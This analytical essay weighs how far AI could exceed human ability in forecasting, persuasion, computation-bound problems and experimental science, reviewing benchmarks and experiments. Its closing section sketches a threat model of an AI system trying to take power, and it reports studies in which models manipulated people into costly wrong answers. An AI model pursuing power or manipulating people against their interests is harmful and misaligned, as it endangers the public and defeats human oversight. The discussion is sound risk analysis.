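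The writer Gwern makes the same objection in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. An ant with billions of years and galaxies of notebooks could perhaps understand human civilisation, but the understanding would be in the notebooks, not the ant.

A defender of Deutsch can answer that a list of steps that long is hardly an explanation, and that mathematicians often find short proofs of results whose first proofs were long. A million people could divide up the million-year proof and check it in a year. But each person would know only that their own part was valid, while a mind that could hold the whole proof at once might see why it worked and use the idea elsewhere.

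Following a program's steps is also different from understanding it. A patient clerk could run a chess program by hand and beat the world champion without knowing why any of the moves were good. The result from computer science therefore doesn't show that people can grasp every explanation. Walsh (2016) points out in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. Deutsch can agree, since he thinks people crossed a threshold that dogs did not. But his argument also requires that there be no further threshold above people, and the dog example gives no reason to believe that.

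Even if Deutsch is right, differences in speed and memory could be decisive. People might in principle understand the plans of a machine that thought 10,000 times faster than they do, but not in time to respond.

### Whether human power lies in tools

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the debate should be about power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they point out that modern people differ little biologically from their distant ancestors but can alter the planet's climate because they have more knowledge and better technology. They regard AI as another such technology, and see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who use it.

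They accept that in chess a person can hardly do better than copy the computer's moves. They attribute this to the computer's speed, which they think matters in few real tasks. Where speed matters, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build a narrow automatic tool and people stay in charge of the whole system.

*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply, objects that the comparison with people who use AI is true by definition, because every improvement in the AI also counts as an improvement in the team. In chess, the former champion Garry Kasparov argued until at least 2017 that a human and a computer together could beat the strongest computer alone, but the reply estimates that the human stopped contributing in about 2013. The reply also names tasks where speed was not the obstacle. For example, researchers trying to predict the shapes of proteins were stuck at about 40 percent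 accuracy until Google DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90 percent.

The objection succeeds against the definition. A team in which the human only approves the machine's decisions may have superhuman abilities, but the human contributes little to those abilities and may not really control them. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that cumulative culture explains much of human power, but AI systems learn from the same culture and can use tools themselves.

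Narayanan and Kapoor also make the testable prediction that AI will far surpass trained people at relatively few real tasks, because in many areas human performance is already close to the "irreducible error", the error that comes from chance. Their two examples are forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections, and persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

### Forecasting

Researchers often grade forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. If an event has a true probability q and a forecaster says p, the expected score is

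q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

For an event with a true probability of 30 percent, q(1 − q) is 0.21, and no amount of skill can reduce it. A forecaster who says 40 percent scores 0.22 on average, only 0.01 worse than the best possible score.

But q depends on what the forecaster knows. A spy who has read the orders for an invasion can be nearly certain it will happen when the public evidence suggests a 30 percent chance. So nobody can work out the irreducible error for an election just from how well people forecast it.

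Ordinary forecasters, at least, are not close to the limit. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017) describes the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. In the first year, its best participants, called superforecasters, had a better Brier score than the rest (0.125 against 0.185). They also predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days away. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is about trained people, so superforecasters are the right comparison.

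The main test of AI against superforecasters is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. As Epoch AI explains, it asks about events that have not yet happened, so no model can have seen the answers in training. Some questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and others from databases of statistics. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported a score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best language model, where lower is better. A month later *AIA Forecaster* presented a system whose results were statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters. In July 2026 the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems had probably caught up. Earlier that year it had projected parity for mid-2027.

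The Forecasting Research Institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it must estimate how they would do on newer questions. It also notes that the margins of error for the AI systems and the superforecasters overlap, which is more consistent with the two being equally good than with one being better. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the AI systems keep improving but are still compared with human predictions from 2024.

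AI has done less well in live contests. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives the results of four contests between bots and professional forecasters on the website Metaculus. A score of 0 is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Contest | Bots' score against professionals | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
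| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |

The professionals' lead did not shrink over the year, although language models improved. Those bots are now old, but Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that in May 2026 AI was still approaching the accuracy of the combined forecast of all Metaculus users and was far behind the professionals.

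Prediction markets are a stricter standard. ForecastBench gives entrants the current market price for each market question, so an entrant can match the market by copying the price. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) examined the 527 forecasters on the site in August 2026. Of those with enough completed questions, 442 did worse than the price, and none reliably beat it. The superforecasters and one AI system came close.

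Market prices may therefore be near the limit of what anyone can infer from public information, though they have not reached it. On 1,610 questions from a prediction market, the system in *AIA Forecaster* did worse than the market, but a combination of the two did better than the market alone, because the system's forecasts contained information that the prices left out.

*AI is not normal technology* says the prediction about forecasting is already on its way to being false. That is premature, because Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not clearly outperform trained people, and parity is consistent with that. If they are right, AI scores should level off soon after passing the superforecasters'. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and to overturn such estimates of its limits. Self-improvement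 might overcome a limit on skill, but it would not let a system predict the toss of a fair coin.

### Persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion applies only to persuading people to act against their own interest. They criticise tests that ask only whether someone believes a claim after talking to an AI. Some tests ask people to give a £20 bonus to charity, but many people give to charity willingly.

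In an experiment published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025, Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 Americans debate a topic online with either another person or GPT-4, a model from 2023. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age and political party. With those facts, GPT-4 was the more persuasive debater 64 percent of the time, excluding ties. Without them, it did about as well as a human. The human opponents were ordinary members of the public, and participants lost nothing by changing their minds.

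Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain to see how persuasiveness improves with model size. Ten times as much training compute increased the average shift in political opinion by only about 1.6 percentage points. Training a model specifically to persuade had a larger effect, though the more persuasive models also made more false statements.

An experiment by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues in 2025 comes closer to testing persuasion when people's own interests are at stake. People took a quiz that paid them for correct answers, while a persuader tried to talk them into either the right answer or a wrong one. Human persuaders, who earned a bonus for succeeding, did so about 60 percent of the time, and the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 68 percent. People whom the AI steered towards wrong answers earned less as a result.

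Those people lost only a little money and didn't know they were acting against their interest. Victims of fraud don't know it either, so the result still matters. But the human persuaders were not professional salespeople or fraudsters, so the result doesn't show how AI compares with trained humans. *AI is not normal technology* also mentions suicides that people have linked to chatbots. These cases are evidence that conversations with AI may contribute to terrible harm, but they don't show whether AI manipulates people better than a human manipulator does.

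Even if AI never becomes much more persuasive than the best humans in a single conversation, it can hold millions of conversations at once. Few organisations could hire that many skilled persuaders.

### Problems that grow too fast

Another objection comes from computational complexity theory, which studies how the work a problem takes grows with its size. A driver who has to make 10 deliveries and return home has about 1.8 million possible routes. With 20 deliveries, there are about 10¹⁸. Clever methods avoid trying every route, but as far as anyone knows, the work needed to guarantee finding the shortest route still grows exponentially. If each extra delivery doubles the work, a computer a million times faster can handle only 20 more deliveries in the same time, since 2²⁰ is about a million.

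Gwern sets out the argument that sceptics build on such problems, which in shortened form is as follows.

1. Most tasks that require intelligence involve problems of this kind.
2. The best reasoner can therefore solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals.
3. Solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly greater rewards.
4. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.

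The first step wrongly treats perfect answers and the hardest cases as what people need in practice. Researchers have found the exact shortest route through 85,900 points, and by 2007 they had a route through 1.9 million cities that was at most 0.05 percent longer than the shortest possible. People can also change the task, for example by putting barcodes on a warehouse floor for a robot that sees poorly to follow. Walsh agrees that the theory is mostly about worst cases, but notes that for some problems even a good approximation is too hard to compute.

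The third and fourth steps fail in contests. In Gwern's example, the best chess program of 2016 should score 94 percent against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. Ignoring draws, it would win about 99.8 percent of five-game matches, because small advantages add up. A slightly better delivery route only saves a little fuel, though it can matter more if a rival company with thin profit margins can't match it.

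The writer Ramez Naam applied the sceptical argument to AI that designs AI. If the difficulty rises with the square of the intelligence wanted, a system twice as intelligent as its makers could design one only √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as those makers, which is about 70 percent of its own level. Gwern replies that the system could do better by copying itself. Naam's calculation also assumes a fixed amount of computing, but a capable system's owners could buy more.

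Greater intelligence would not help much with some tasks. A computer that tried 10¹⁸ keys per second would need about ten trillion years to try every possible 128-bit encryption key, and being cleverer doesn't help unless the attacker finds a flaw in the encryption method. But attackers rarely need to guess keys. Gwern describes how the US National Security Agency intercepts computers in the post, obtains keys through the courts and exploits mistakes in software. A cleverer attacker could gain a lot by finding such mistakes, because widely used software contains many that nobody has found.

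### Waiting for the world

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence" in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. In economics, the marginal return to an input is the extra output from one more unit of it when everything else stays the same. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. Similarly, a brilliant biologist still has to wait for cells to grow. Amodei also lists missing data, chaotic systems, human rules and the laws of physics as possible limits on what intelligence can achieve.

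He nevertheless expects powerful AI to achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years, which is about ten times the normal speed. Suppose that a fraction w of a project's time goes on waiting that nobody can shorten. Even if all the thinking took no time, the project could go at most

1 / w

times faster. If half the time is waiting, the limit is a factor of two. To go ten times faster, waiting can take up no more than a tenth of the present time, so Amodei's forecast requires AI to cut down the waiting as well as the thinking.

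AI could do that by choosing better experiments. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, so a system that could pick the successful ones in advance would make most of the trials unnecessary. Amodei's own example is CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system. Scientists had known of it since the 1980s, but it took them about 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. A better thinker might have seen this much sooner.

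Narayanan and Kapoor give reasons to expect a slower pace. New methods have little effect until people have built products from them and learned to use them, which took decades with electricity and computers. They think this process is always slow where safety is at stake. Choosing the right drug also doesn't shorten its trial. To learn whether it prevents heart attacks over five years, doctors have to wait five years or rely on an indirect measure. Amodei anticipates this objection and argues that intelligence finds ways around such obstacles over time. That seems right for many of them, but his figure of ten is then a guess about how quickly those ways will be found.

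Chaos is harder for intelligence to overcome, because predicting a chaotic system depends on accurate measurements, which intelligence can help to use but can't replace. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors in the starting measurements grow until the forecast is useless. If errors double every two days, measurements ten times as accurate extend a forecast by less than a week, and measurements a million times as accurate extend it by about 40 days.

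Gwern quotes a remark, attributed to John von Neumann, that people will predict stable processes and control unstable ones. Von Neumann hoped to steer the weather with small, well-placed pushes. But steering a chaotic system requires predicting what each push will do, and the physicist Freeman Dyson, who recorded the remark, judged that the plan had failed for this reason. Control works better when engineers can simplify the surroundings, as with the barcodes in the warehouse.

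### What experts need in order to become experts

Sotala used research on human experts to study the limits of AI. Experts seem to succeed by learning which few features of a situation matter, so they often know what to do without comparing options. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that people can learn this only where events follow regular patterns and practice brings quick, clear feedback. Weather forecasters and chess masters work under both conditions, but parole officers and stockbrokers do not, and even with long experience they do little better than beginners.

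Better performance may be possible even in fields where human experts do badly. Intelligence analysts are listed with stockbrokers among the experts who perform poorly, because their cases differ and they often never learn whether they were right. Yet superforecasters, who practised with clear scores, reportedly did about 30 percent better than analysts with access to secret information. That figure comes from an unnamed participant, and the US intelligence agencies have not confirmed it.

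Sotala expects AI to improve on people partly through a larger working memory. Klein estimates that a person imagining how events might unfold can handle only about three causes and six steps. An AI system could follow many more, examine several possibilities at once and correct its model whenever a prediction failed. Sotala concludes that prediction has limits but that AI could still substantially outperform humans.

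One of his examples also suggests that the extra causes may add little. A professor used just three (inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange) to predict fairly accurately how Poland's economy would respond to the end of socialism. The main thing the prediction left out was that the government would close fewer factories than it had promised. A larger model would have helped only if someone had thought to include the government's caution and been able to estimate it.

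Machines can sometimes make up for poor feedback by learning from far more cases than one person sees. But a prison's records can't show what prisoners who were denied parole would have done if released, so even a perfect learner would have to guess. Some questions have no useful evidence, such as Kahneman and Klein's question of how the twentieth century would have gone if Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been born female. It would surely have been very different, but nobody can work out how.

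### Where the room is, and what it means for risk

Walsh sees no reason to think either that human intelligence is near a limit or that the limit is far above us. He is right that no general argument settles this. The physical limits on computing are far above the brain's capacity, but we can't infer from them how much a better thinker could achieve. We do have evidence from single tasks. The best human draughts player was already close to perfect play, while chess programs are rated hundreds of points above the best human.

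| Type of task | What limits a better thinker | Likely headroom above the best people |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, programming and finding flaws in software | the cost of searching for an answer | large |
| Biology and engineering | the time that experiments and construction take | large, but slow to use |
| Persuasion | people's own interests and suspicions | modest in one conversation, larger across millions |
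| Forecasting politics a few months ahead | chance and secret information | small, on present evidence |
| Guessing encryption keys or distant weather | the number of possibilities, or chaos | almost none |

The first row includes some of the most worrying skills for AI safety, those needed to break into computers and to speed up AI research. Developers can train systems well past the human level at these skills because the results are easy to check. Neither task requires predicting elections.

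Limits on prediction and on the speed of construction would still give people some protection. A system that tried to take power would have to deal with governments and crowds that it could predict little better than a superforecaster can, so its plans could go wrong. If it needed its own factories, it would have to wait while someone built them, and people might notice. But in a conflict it would only need to do better than its human opponents, who face the same uncertainty. As in a chess match, a small advantage could be enough to win if the system could use it many times and survive its mistakes.
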